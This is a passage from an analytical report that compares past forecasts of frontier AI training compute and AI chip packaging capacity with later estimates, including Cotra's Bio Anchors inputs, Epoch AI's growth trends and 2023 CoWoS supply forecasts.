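Even a large change in the price of compute would only slightly change when the cost on the trend line passes US GDP, because that cost doubles every few months. If the price halved every four years, the cost would pass GDP in November 2026. If the price halved every two years, the cost would pass GDP in May 2027.

They treated chip supply the same way. From Nvidia's sales, they estimated that data centers received about 35 million AI accelerators a year, and they assumed that each lasted three years and performed 163 × 10¹² operations a second. By December 2025, a model on the trend line would have needed every one of those chips for three years. They acknowledged that 35 million was probably too high, and it was much too high. Three years of chips at that rate would equal about 17 million H100s. Epoch AI's sales data, which begin in 2022 and so leave out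 older chips, show a world stock of about 0.3 million H100e at the end of that year. Even dividing the supply estimate by fifty brings the date forward by only about 19 months.

Lohn and Musser also thought that passing data between thousands of processors would become harder as models grew. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have broken. GPT-3 was below the trend line. Nvidia researchers had estimated that training a trillion-parameter model would take 42,000 petaflop/s-days, which would have put it a year behind the trend if it had come out in October 2021.

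Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last, and by the evidence above it had already ended before they wrote. They were less successful at predicting what would come next. They suggested that OpenAI had turned from training bigger models to adapting GPT-3 for products, and that this might explain why GPT-4 was taking so long. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, with an estimated 65 times GPT-3's compute. A later CSET brief, *Summary of Scaling AI*, described the compute of the largest models as growing more slowly since the start of the decade. That was true compared with 11.5x a year, but the brief also reported slowing demand for the largest models, while the compute of the largest training run has grown about fourfold a year since GPT-3. Lohn and Musser showed that the earlier rate could not continue, but they did not estimate what slower rate would follow.

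### Cotra's projection of spending and price

Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) she announced the work, now usually called Bio Anchors because several of its estimates of the compute needed came from biology, such as the computing power of the human brain. As part of it, she needed a forecast of the compute that developers could afford, and she built this from two quantities:

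> compute of the largest run = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar

When two quantities multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add, as Open Philanthropy later set out in a successor to Cotra's model. A forecaster who expects spending to triple and compute per dollar to grow 1.3x each year is therefore predicting that training compute will grow 3.9x a year. Cotra added a third trend for better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given result but don't affect how many operations a run uses.

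Her main assumptions for 2025 and later, in 2020 dollars, were:

| Quantity | Cotra's assumption |
|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive run in 2025 | $1 billion |
| Growth in that cost after 2025 | Doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| Compute per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Fall in the price of compute | Halves every two and a half years |

The 2025 price came from an estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 and two halvings of the price over the next five years. Multiplying 2025 spending by FLOP per dollar gives a largest run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The log error is −0.1 relative to Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶, and +0.1 and 0 relative to the later estimates for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, both released that February. All three errors are well within the uncertainty of the outcomes. Cotra's number also implied that training compute would grow about 4x a year from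 GPT-3, which is close to what happened. The best-known published trend at the time had an annual growth factor nearly three times as large.

### Why the split forecast did better

The compute used in the largest training run grew because computing became cheaper and spending per run rose. The price of computing has fallen fairly steadily for decades. Spending on a single run can rise very quickly while it is small, but eventually it can't grow faster than the budgets of the companies that pay for it. Epoch AI notes that spending on compute for machine learning grew much faster than Moore's law over the decade before its 2023 study. Most of the growth therefore came from spending, which has a hard limit, and a line fitted to total compute does not show this.

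If hardware prices did not fall, a doubling every 3.4 months would raise the hardware cost of the largest training runs from $5 million to $1 trillion in five years. In OpenAI's 2018 analysis, Amodei and Hernandez thought that this hardware cost a few million dollars to buy. They noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware and concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable.

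Extending the 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero to 2025 gives 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP. At Cotra's price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that would cost about $64 trillion, more than twice the GDP of the United States. Anyone who had converted the forecast to dollars would have rejected it, but on a logarithmic chart of FLOP it looks like a continuation of the past.

Forecasting spending and hardware costs separately doesn't by itself produce a good forecast. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes how the organisers matched the tournament's questions to Cotra's inputs. The superforecasters' answers differed substantially from hers on hardware costs and willingness to spend, and using their median answers in her model moved its median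 date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090.

In one version of Cotra's spreadsheet that uses the tournament's inputs, the largest run in 2025 costs $35 million and a dollar buys 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which implies a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a log error of −1.3. The price in that version was probably closer to the truth than Cotra's, as the next calculation suggests, but the spending figure was more than ten times too low. The forecasters gave their final answers at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Cotra did better mainly because she judged in 2020 that some developer would soon be willing to pay about a billion dollars for one run.

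### Right parts or cancelling errors

Checking Cotra's two parts separately requires knowing what Grok 4 cost. The table shows the cost of its estimated 246 million H100-hours at three possible rates.

| Price per H100-hour | Cost of the run | FLOP per dollar | Log error in spending | Log error in FLOP per dollar | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $246 million | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | +0.61 | −0.71 | −0.10 |
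| $2 | $492 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | +0.31 | −0.41 | −0.10 |
| $4 | $984 million | 5.1 × 10¹⁷ | +0.01 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The sum is the same in each row because the total compute is the same. If the true price was $4, both parts were nearly right. If it was $1, both were wrong by a factor of four or five, in opposite directions.

The middle row is probably the closest. An H100 that costs $33,000 and runs continuously for four years works out at $0.94 an hour before anyone pays for networking, electricity or the building, so $1 is too low for the full cost. A developer that owns hundreds of thousands of chips probably pays well under $4. If the price was $2, Cotra had spending about twice too high and compute per dollar about 2.5 times too low. Had both errors gone the same way, her forecast would have missed by a factor of five. (Converting Grok 4's cost to 2020 dollars, as Cotra's model requires,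 would make both errors slightly larger and leave the total unchanged.)

A separate calculation gives a similar answer for spending. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year (90% interval 36–66%). Training compute grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. At 49% a year, cheaper chips account for a factor of about 8, so spending on the largest run must have risen about 200-fold. Lohn and Musser estimate that GPT-3 cost $1.65 million to $4.6 million, which implies $330 million to $930 million for Grok 4. Cotra's $1 billion is just above this range, which suggests that she overestimated spending by a factor of about 1.1 to 3.

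Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, which means that performance per dollar rises 32% a year and quadruples in five years. At Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, it rises about sevenfold over the same period. The difference is 0.26 in log units, more than half of her price error in the middle row.

So Cotra's score of −0.1 was partly luck, but each component of her forecast was probably within a factor of three at a five-year range. By comparison, the spending figure from the 2022 tournament was more than ten times too low. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, also calls her "pretty close" on spending and on FLOP per dollar. It compares her yearly growth rates with Epoch AI's figures, so it tests the slope of each trend, while the table above tests its level in 2025. Its main criticism is that Cotra expected algorithms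 to improve about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figures suggest they improved about 200% a year. This error affected her date for transformative AI far more than any error in compute, because it compounded with smaller errors that also made the date too late.

### Her revisions and the years after 2025

In 2022 Cotra concluded that her estimate of compute per dollar in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low, after combining three corrections by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. She kept the same rate of price decline. Applying the correction to her 2025 projection gives about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, so with $1 billion of spending the projected largest run becomes 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The log error changes from −0.1 to +0.9.

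Her forecast would have got worse because she fixed only one of two errors that had been cancelling each other out. The correction was probably also too large. At $2 an hour, Grok 4's training worked out to about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, roughly a quarter of the corrected figure and two and a half times the original one. Hardly anyone could have known this in 2022, when there was no billion-dollar training run to check the figures against.

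Cotra also came to doubt that spending would simply follow a trend, arguing that if AI systems made money, investment in hardware and research would probably rise faster than her model allowed. She still thought the spending boom would be hard to sustain if it did not lead to transformative AI, and that growth would slow at some point in the 2040s or 2050s, when developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training. By the time she expressed these doubts, her personal median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI had moved from about 2050 to 2040.

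Growth slows much sooner in the original projection. With spending doubling every two years and compute prices halving every two and a half, the largest training run grows only about 1.9x a year after 2025. That run would use about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and 9 × 10²⁷ in 2030, and spending would not reach the limit of 1% of GDP until the early 2040s. The 2026 figure can't be checked yet because there are no public compute estimates for that year's flagship models.

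Companies' total spending on compute suggests that Cotra expected the slowdown too early. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year in November 2026, and OpenAI's 3x, compared with the 1.4x a year that Cotra assumed for the largest run. These totals include experiments and serving customers, so they can grow without larger training runs. But if spending on the largest runs keeps growing 3x a year, the ratio of actual spending to her projection will roughly double each year.

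## Epoch AI's fitted trend of four to five times a year

Cotra forecast spending and the price of compute separately, whereas Epoch AI has mostly fitted a single trend to training compute itself. Since 2022, its main estimate of growth has stayed between 4x and 5x a year. Extending that trend from GPT-4 gives 5 to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, which used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶. The same trend overestimated the training compute of GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship, by a factor of about ten. Public data is too limited to tell whether the largest training runs have kept up with the trend in 2026.

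### Two growth rates from one dataset

In February 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.4x a year since 2010 (95% interval 3.8x to 5.3x), doubling about every six months. From late 2015 a few companies had trained models 10 to 100 times larger than the rest, and the researchers fitted a separate trend to those models. They counted a model as "large-scale" if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date. Twenty models from 2016 to early 2022 qualified, and their compute had grown only 2.3x a year (1.6x to 3.0x).

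The general growth rate of 4.4x a year would have predicted the largest training run much better than the 2.3x rate for the largest models, which a forecaster would naturally have used. Extrapolated from GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP to Grok 4's release, the general rate gives 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a log error of +0.09. The rate for the largest models gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a log error of −1.35.

The slower rate reflected a few unusual years. Record compute only about doubled between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020, and those 31 months made up about two-fifths of the period behind the large-scale fit. Sevilla and colleagues offered several possible causes, including the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of building very large clusters, limited budgets, and companies not publishing their largest models. Some of these, such as the shortage, were temporary, while others, such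 as limited budgets, might last, but the data in early 2022 could not show which mattered most.

The same dataset helps explain OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time. Sevilla and colleagues found a similar doubling time, 3.7 months, for 31 models published between AlexNet and the end of 2017. When they extended the period to February 2022, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months.

### Projections that assumed a slowdown

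In 2022 Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Sevilla published projections with Epoch AI in which the six-month doubling eventually slows to the pace before 2010, a doubling about every 20 months. They reasoned, as Carey had, that spending on training can't outgrow the economy for long, and they repeated Carey's calculation with the slower six-month doubling. They found that fast growth can last about 8 more years if the cost of computation takes 12 years to fall tenfold, about 12 if it takes seven years and specialised chips help, and about 18 if it takes four years. They gave these scenarios weights of 75%, 20% and 5% and simulated 10,000 possible paths.

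The median path reaches 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, with an interval from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Against Grok 4 the log error is −0.8, and Grok 4's estimate is 3.6 times the top of the interval. Some of the gap may depend on which point in 2025 the projection refers to. If "2025" means the start of the year, the largest model released by then was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the error is +0.2. If the projection is extended to July at its own growth rate, the error against Grok 4 is about −0.5.

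The assumed slowdown explains little of this error. The formula Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla used has growth returning to a slow rate around 2030, which lowers the average rate between 2022 and 2025 only from 4x to about 3.6x a year. This reduces the 2025 figure by a factor of about 1.4, or 0.14 in log units.

The slowdown matters more for 2030, where the median is 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the interval runs from 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the largest run that electric power would allow by 2030, 2 × 10²⁹, is near the top of that range. To reach the median by the middle of 2030, the record has to grow only about 2.5x a year from Grok 4, so a projection that was too low for 2025 could still prove accurate or even too high for 2030. The paper presents these figures as projections rather than predictions, with no expectation that they will be especially accurate.

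### Changing the definition of the frontier

In May 2024 Epoch AI refitted the trend with 333 compute estimates, up from 98, and changed its definition of a frontier model to one whose training compute was among the ten largest at its release. For 2010 to May 2024, the same data show growth of 3.7x a year under the old large-scale definition and 5.3x under the new one. Compounded over five years, the two rates give totals that differ by a factor of six.

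Epoch AI preferred the new definition because small models and outliers affect it less. Adding many small models to the database changes the average against which the old method measured each model, and so can change which large models qualify. Adding them doesn't affect a list of the ten largest. The choice of ten doesn't matter much, since every list length from five to 20 gives growth of between 5.1x and 5.5x a year.

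Growth among the ten largest models had also slowed, most likely around 2018. Epoch AI estimated it at 4.2x a year after that (90% interval 3.6x to 4.9x), excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. It removed them because DeepMind used most of their compute to simulate games that generated training data, which makes them unrepresentative of how other models are trained. Including both lowers the later rate to 3.3x, because two very high points near the start of the period flatten the fitted trend. Growth might have slowed because small early experiments had caught up with the hardware already available, though Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters.

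Training compute grew fastest for language models, at 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024. They started far below the frontier and caught up around the time of GPT-3. After mid-2020, training compute for the ten largest language models grew about 5x a year.

Each of these rates can be extended from GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, to Grok 4's release 2.3 years later:

| Models in the 2024 fit | Growth per year | Value in July 2025 (FLOP) | Log error against Grok 4 |
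|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models since 2010 | 4.1x | 5.3 × 10²⁶ | +0.02 |
| Old large-scale definition, since 2010 | 3.7x | 4.2 × 10²⁶ | −0.08 |
| Ten largest, since 2010 | 5.3x | 9.6 × 10²⁶ | +0.28 |
| Ten largest, since 2018, without the two AlphaGo systems | 4.2x | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | +0.05 |
| Ten largest, since 2018, with them | 3.3x | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | −0.19 |
| Notable language models since June 2017 | 9.5x | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | +0.87 |
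| Ten largest language models since mid-2020 | 5.0x | 8.4 × 10²⁶ | +0.22 |

Epoch AI recommended 4–5x a year as a baseline for future growth, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups. It made that recommendation 14 months before Grok 4, so this comparison is a fair test, and the baseline did well. The only row with a large error is the fit for all language models, whose growth Epoch AI had already explained as language models catching up. The other errors are too small to rank the methods because the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are so uncertain.

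Epoch AI's own check was weaker because it tested the trend on models that were already in the data behind it. Extending GPT-3's compute at 4x and 5x a year gave 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's release date and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ for Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, and these ranges contain the estimates for both models. A stricter version in the same analysis used only models from before June 2020 and found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the ten largest. Extended from GPT-3 to July 2025, those rates give 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The range includes the estimate for Grok 4 but is about fifty-fold wide, so the method would have been much less informative in 2020 than the close fit in 2024 suggests.

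### The latest figure

Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Its 2024 analysis found the same rate for the largest language models after mid-2020, so the new figure is not a sign of faster growth since 2024. The earlier headline figure of 4–5x also covered other kinds of model and longer periods.

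The trend of four to five times a year describes the five largest models at each date, and their compute can grow faster than that of the single largest model. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute of the largest model grew 4.2x a year. GPT-3 used far more compute than most language models of its time, and rivals have since narrowed the gap, which raises the growth rate for the group but not for the largest model. A forecaster who starts from the largest known run should therefore probably use a rate nearer 4x than 5x.

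Few models from 2026 seem to have entered the fit. According to the dashboard that Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the trend among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x a year, growth from early 2020 would reach 10,000-fold in late 2025 and exceed 50,000-fold by November 2026. The 10,000 is a round number, but it suggests that the current rate reflects little of what happened to training compute in 2026.

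### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model than for the one before, a pattern that implied about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. The estimate for GPT-5 published in June 2026 was 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a sixth of the later figure for GPT-4.5. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from GPT-4 gives 5.6 to 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by GPT-5's release in August 2025, about 9 to 16 times the published estimate (a log₁₀ error of +1.0 to +1.2).

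Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) bases its explanation on the difference between pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further on particular tasks, often by rewarding it for solving problems whose answers can be checked. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

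If a training run uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and one for post-training, tripling the post-training raises the total from 101 to 103 and improves the model at least as much as tripling the pre-training, which would raise the total to 301. Epoch AI estimated that new post-training methods could match a model's earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, although it had limited data and the saving varied between benchmarks.

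OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Post-training also requires good training tasks, which people have to design and collect. OpenAI was short of time, since Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

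Chips were also scarce. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI data analyst Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, it would take about 320,000 H100s, nearly two-thirds of that fleet. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments, and he said that tying up about half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible".

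OpenAI's final run was smaller, but Epoch AI estimated that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, based on projections reported by The Information, a technology news site. More of the money was going to experiments.

### The case that the break was temporary

Post-training could improve models with little extra compute only while it was small. Starting from the same 101 units, increasing post-training tenfold raises the total to 110, and increasing it a hundredfold raises the total to 200. A thousandfold increase raises the total to 1,100, and by then scaling post-training further takes about as much compute as scaling a whole run. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months.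 In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that this pace could last little more than a year and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

It also gave reasons for doubt. Developers might run short of good pre-training data or suitable tasks for post-training. Training compute might also become harder to count, because a developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the large model's compute belongs in the smaller one's total.

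One of the original constraints, the supply of chips, has since eased a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take less than a fifth of the company's chips for 90 days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. That fits Epoch AI's prediction but is weak evidence for it, since a company could describe a model that way whether or not the model used more compute than GPT-4.5. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size or parameter count, so outsiders can't count the operations used to train it.

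Even if the largest training runs resume their old growth, they may not produce the best models. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Growth of five times a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. The trend held for the largest training runs because xAI and OpenAI each trained at least one very large model, but neither Grok 4 nor GPT-4.5 was clearly better than smaller rivals. A regulator or investor could therefore have an accurate forecast of the largest runs and still learn little from it about the models that people use.

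### What the trend requires in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, the fitted rates imply these values for the record:

| Starting run | At 4x a year | At 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

At 40% utilisation for 90 days, the lowest of these would take about 1.1 million H100s and the highest about 2.5 million. The largest known data center, with 1.5 million H100 equivalents, could barely reach growth of 4x a year, or 5x from Grok 4. It could not reach the highest figure without a much longer run. A model released in November would also have finished training earlier, when the site may have been smaller.

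These values have log errors of +0.8 to +1.2 relative to the training compute estimate for Grok 4, but most of that apparent error could be due to the lack of estimates for 2026 flagship models.

You's forecast is one reason to think the line may really be too high. Late in 2025, according to Transformer, he estimated that no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would appear until 2027. A line that starts at Grok 4 and grows 4x a year passes that level in January 2026. If he is right and pre-training still makes up nearly all the compute, the 4x line will be at least 3.4 times too high by the end of November, a log error of +0.5. If developers now spend as much compute on post-training as on pre-training, the total could pass 10²⁷ FLOP while pre-training stays below it.

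Companies have the money for larger runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The public figures don't show how much of that went into any single final training run.

### Counting models above a threshold

Some rules depend on how many models pass a fixed level of compute, which can't be worked out from the largest run alone. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects this number. It first estimates the largest run from investment, chip price-performance and training time, which together give growth of 4.6x a year. It then spreads the other models below that run in the same pattern as in past years, adjusting for the total number of models and how many cluster near the top.

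| Scenario | Largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, start of 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The investment figures are partly a matter of judgement. Epoch AI first drafted higher figures for the median and aggressive scenarios, then cut them after finding that the combined training runs would need an unreasonable amount of electricity by 2030. It also asked 13 of its own staff for forecasts and checked that the scenarios roughly matched them.

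The median scenario also projected 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. Epoch AI's published estimates have since shown only three or four, a log error of +0.4 to +0.5. At least two things could have lowered the count. Developers may have disclosed less than the projection assumed. It covers only models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, and it assumed that developers would keep disclosing enough for such estimates at roughly the historical rate. In 2023 Epoch AI had estimates for 44 of 70 notable models. Developers also turned to post-training smaller models, which keeps many of the best ones below 10²⁶ FLOP. The published counts can't separate the two effects. The difference matters to regulators because the rules cover large models even when their compute is unreported, but not models that stay small.

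### Longer runs and why they have to stop

Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs, and runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x), based on 38 models with known durations. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, most of the rest to using more chips (40% of the growth for the ten largest models and 48% for the five largest), and the remainder to faster chips.

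The one-third share may be too high for recent years. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.4x a year is only about a fifth of growth of 5x a year, and about a quarter of growth of 4x.

Very long runs become wasteful because better chips and algorithms arrive while they are under way. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and has to decide how many years before that date, L, to start. An earlier start gives more training time but ties the run to older hardware and methods. If hardware and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, then

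> value of the run ∝ L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and chip price-performance 1.35x, or about 4x together. This is a continuous growth rate g of about 1.4 a year, which puts the limit on the length of a training run, 1/g, at about 8.6 months. The limit would be about 12 months if algorithms improved only 2x a year, and under 6 months if they improved 6x. Epoch AI's interval for the limit is 6 to 14 months. It expects training times to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If training runs took three months in mid-2025 and lengthened 1.4x a year, they would reach 8.6 months in the second half of 2028.

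The calculation assumes that progress is steady and that a developer can't change the chips or methods once training starts. Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly bought chips during a run, which weakens the argument for the hardware part of g. This objection applies less to algorithmic progress, which makes up most of g.

When training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 4–5x a year to 2.9–3.6x, unless developers add chips faster. If longer runs account for a third of growth, the rate falls to 2.5–2.9x.

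How quickly developers can add chips depends partly on how large a single site can become. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3x a year. A developer that always used all of the largest site and trained 1.4x longer each year could increase its training compute about 4.6x a year. Once its runs stopped getting longer, growth would slow to 3.3x a year unless it built clusters more quickly or spread each run across several sites.

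## The 2023 forecasts of packaging capacity and H100 supply

Supply-chain forecasts attracted much more attention in mid-2023, when demand following ChatGPT exceeded what Nvidia could ship and analysts tried to estimate how many AI chips the industry could make. The forecasts published by August 2023 underestimated packaging capacity at the end of 2024 by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4. One August forecast of the number of H100s was almost exactly right, but its publisher badly misjudged how much of that kind of supply would go into a single training run.

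### Why forecasters watched packaging

In July 2023, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis examined the H100's inputs in *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) and found that logic wafers were not limiting Nvidia's output. Demand for phones and computers was so weak that TSMC was using less than 70% of its 5-nanometre capacity. Nvidia had ordered wafers early, and TSMC stored them almost finished until packaging capacity was available.

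Memory and packaging had no such slack. AI chips already used most of both, and Patel and colleagues wrote that these chips had absorbed all the spare capacity by the first quarter of 2023. They called CoWoS packaging "the real bottleneck" and said HBM was also in short supply. SK Hynix made more than 95% of HBM3, the memory in most H100s.

The 2023 forecasters probably picked the right inputs, packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used nine-tenths of the world's packaging and memory in 2025 but only a tenth of its advanced logic, which supports that choice. The forecasters' errors came from misjudging how fast packaging and memory would expand.

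### Forecasts of packaging capacity

The forecast that looks worst in hindsight appears in *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough*, a retrospective by the analyst Ben Bajarin (2026). Bajarin cites an August 2023 forecast, from an unnamed third party, of about 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month across the industry, rising to 20,000–25,000 in the second half of 2024 and 25,000–30,000 in 2025. Only its starting point matches another public forecast from that summer. TrendForce (2023) reported in the same month that equipment limits would hold TSMC to 12,000 wafers a month at the end of the year, and that other suppliers might reach 3,000.

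Several other forecasts covered the same period:

- In June 2023, TrendForce's *Major CSPs Aggressively Constructing AI Servers and Boosting Demand for AI Chips* (2023) gave 12,000 wafers a month at TSMC by the end of the year and growth of 30–40% in advanced packaging in 2024, which implies about 15,600–16,800.
- Also in 2023, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities* relayed reports of 11,000 by the end of 2023 and 14,500–16,600 a year later, warning that the sources were unofficial.
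- In August, JPMorgan expected 28,000–30,000 by the end of 2024, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023).
- In November, the Taiwanese outlet UDN reported a target of 35,000, as TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Demand Surges from NVIDIA, Apple, AMD, Broadcom, Marvell* (2023) relates.
- In May 2024, TrendForce itself expected nearly 40,000, in a release that TechPowerUp reposted.

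The later estimate for the end of 2024 is 35,000–40,000 wafers a month. The errors below compare the midpoints.

| Forecast for the end of 2024 | Made in | Wafers a month | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports relayed by Tom's Hardware | 2023 | 14,500–16,600 | −0.38 |
| TrendForce | June 2023 | 15,600–16,800 | −0.36 |
| Third party cited by Bajarin | August 2023 | 20,000–25,000 | −0.22 |
| JPMorgan | August 2023 | 28,000–30,000 | −0.11 |
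| UDN | November 2023 | 35,000 | −0.03 |
| TrendForce | May 2024 | nearly 40,000 | +0.03 |

Forecasts usually improve as the date gets closer, but these all began too low, which is more suspicious than if some had begun too high. JPMorgan's forecast was much better than the third party's from the same month. JPMorgan expected expansion to speed up notably in the second half of 2024, whereas the third party expected capacity to grow by half in 2024 and by less than a quarter in 2025.

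The third party's forecast for 2025 has a log error of −0.41 against the estimated 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of that year, or −0.29 if "2025" means the middle of the year. Bajarin gives a larger miss, a factor of 2.7 to 3.2, but he compares the old forecast with a January 2025 forecast of more than 80,000 wafers a month at TSMC, which now looks slightly too high.

The estimate for the end of 2025 also began as a forecast. Nenni marked his 2025 figure as an estimate when he posted *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, one of the sources Epoch AI uses. Chip sales provide a rough check, because Epoch AI used them to calculate that the chips took up nine-tenths of packaging supply. If capacity had been 20% lower, those chips would have needed more wafers than existed, so the 2025 figure can't be far above the truth unless the chip counts are also too high. It could be too low,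 which would make the 2023 forecasts worse.

### Plans that were still changing

The forecasters mostly treated TSMC's expansion plan as the limit on what it could build. But a plan made in mid-2023 reflected the orders placed by then, and customers kept ordering more.

In June 2023 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a customer had telephoned within the previous two days to ask for a big increase in CoWoS capacity, and that the company was still evaluating the request. In July TSMC planned to double capacity and expected the shortage to ease by the end of 2024, according to TrendForce (2024). The same month Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) reported in *AI Expansion* that TSMC was placing rush orders with equipment makers. By November Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Marvell were also asking for more capacity, and the reported target had risen to about 20% above the planned doubling. In March 2024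 TSMC placed another wave of equipment orders for delivery in the fourth quarter. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sensing Increased Orders Again, CoWoS Production Capacity Surges* (2024) said these could take CoWoS capacity past 40,000 wafers a month.

These dates show how far ahead a capacity plan can be trusted. Equipment ordered in March could arrive in the fourth quarter, so for at least seven months after August 2023, TSMC could still place new orders that would raise capacity at the end of 2024. Capacity at the end of 2023 was much closer to fixed. The forecasts for that date support this, with log errors of −0.12 for the reports in Tom's Hardware, −0.08 for TrendForce and about zero for the third party, measured against an estimate of 13,000–16,000.

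A more useful ceiling was already public. In June 2023 TSMC opened a packaging plant at Zhunan in Taiwan with enough cleanroom space, according to Patel and colleagues, for potentially a million wafers a year. That is about 83,000 a month, more than the company's estimated CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025. The space was for several kinds of advanced packaging and had few tools in it, so 83,000 would not have been a reasonable forecast. But it showed that TSMC had enough floor space to go far beyond its plan. A forecaster could have used the plan as the low end of a range and the floor space as the high end, which would have given a wide range that contained the outcome.

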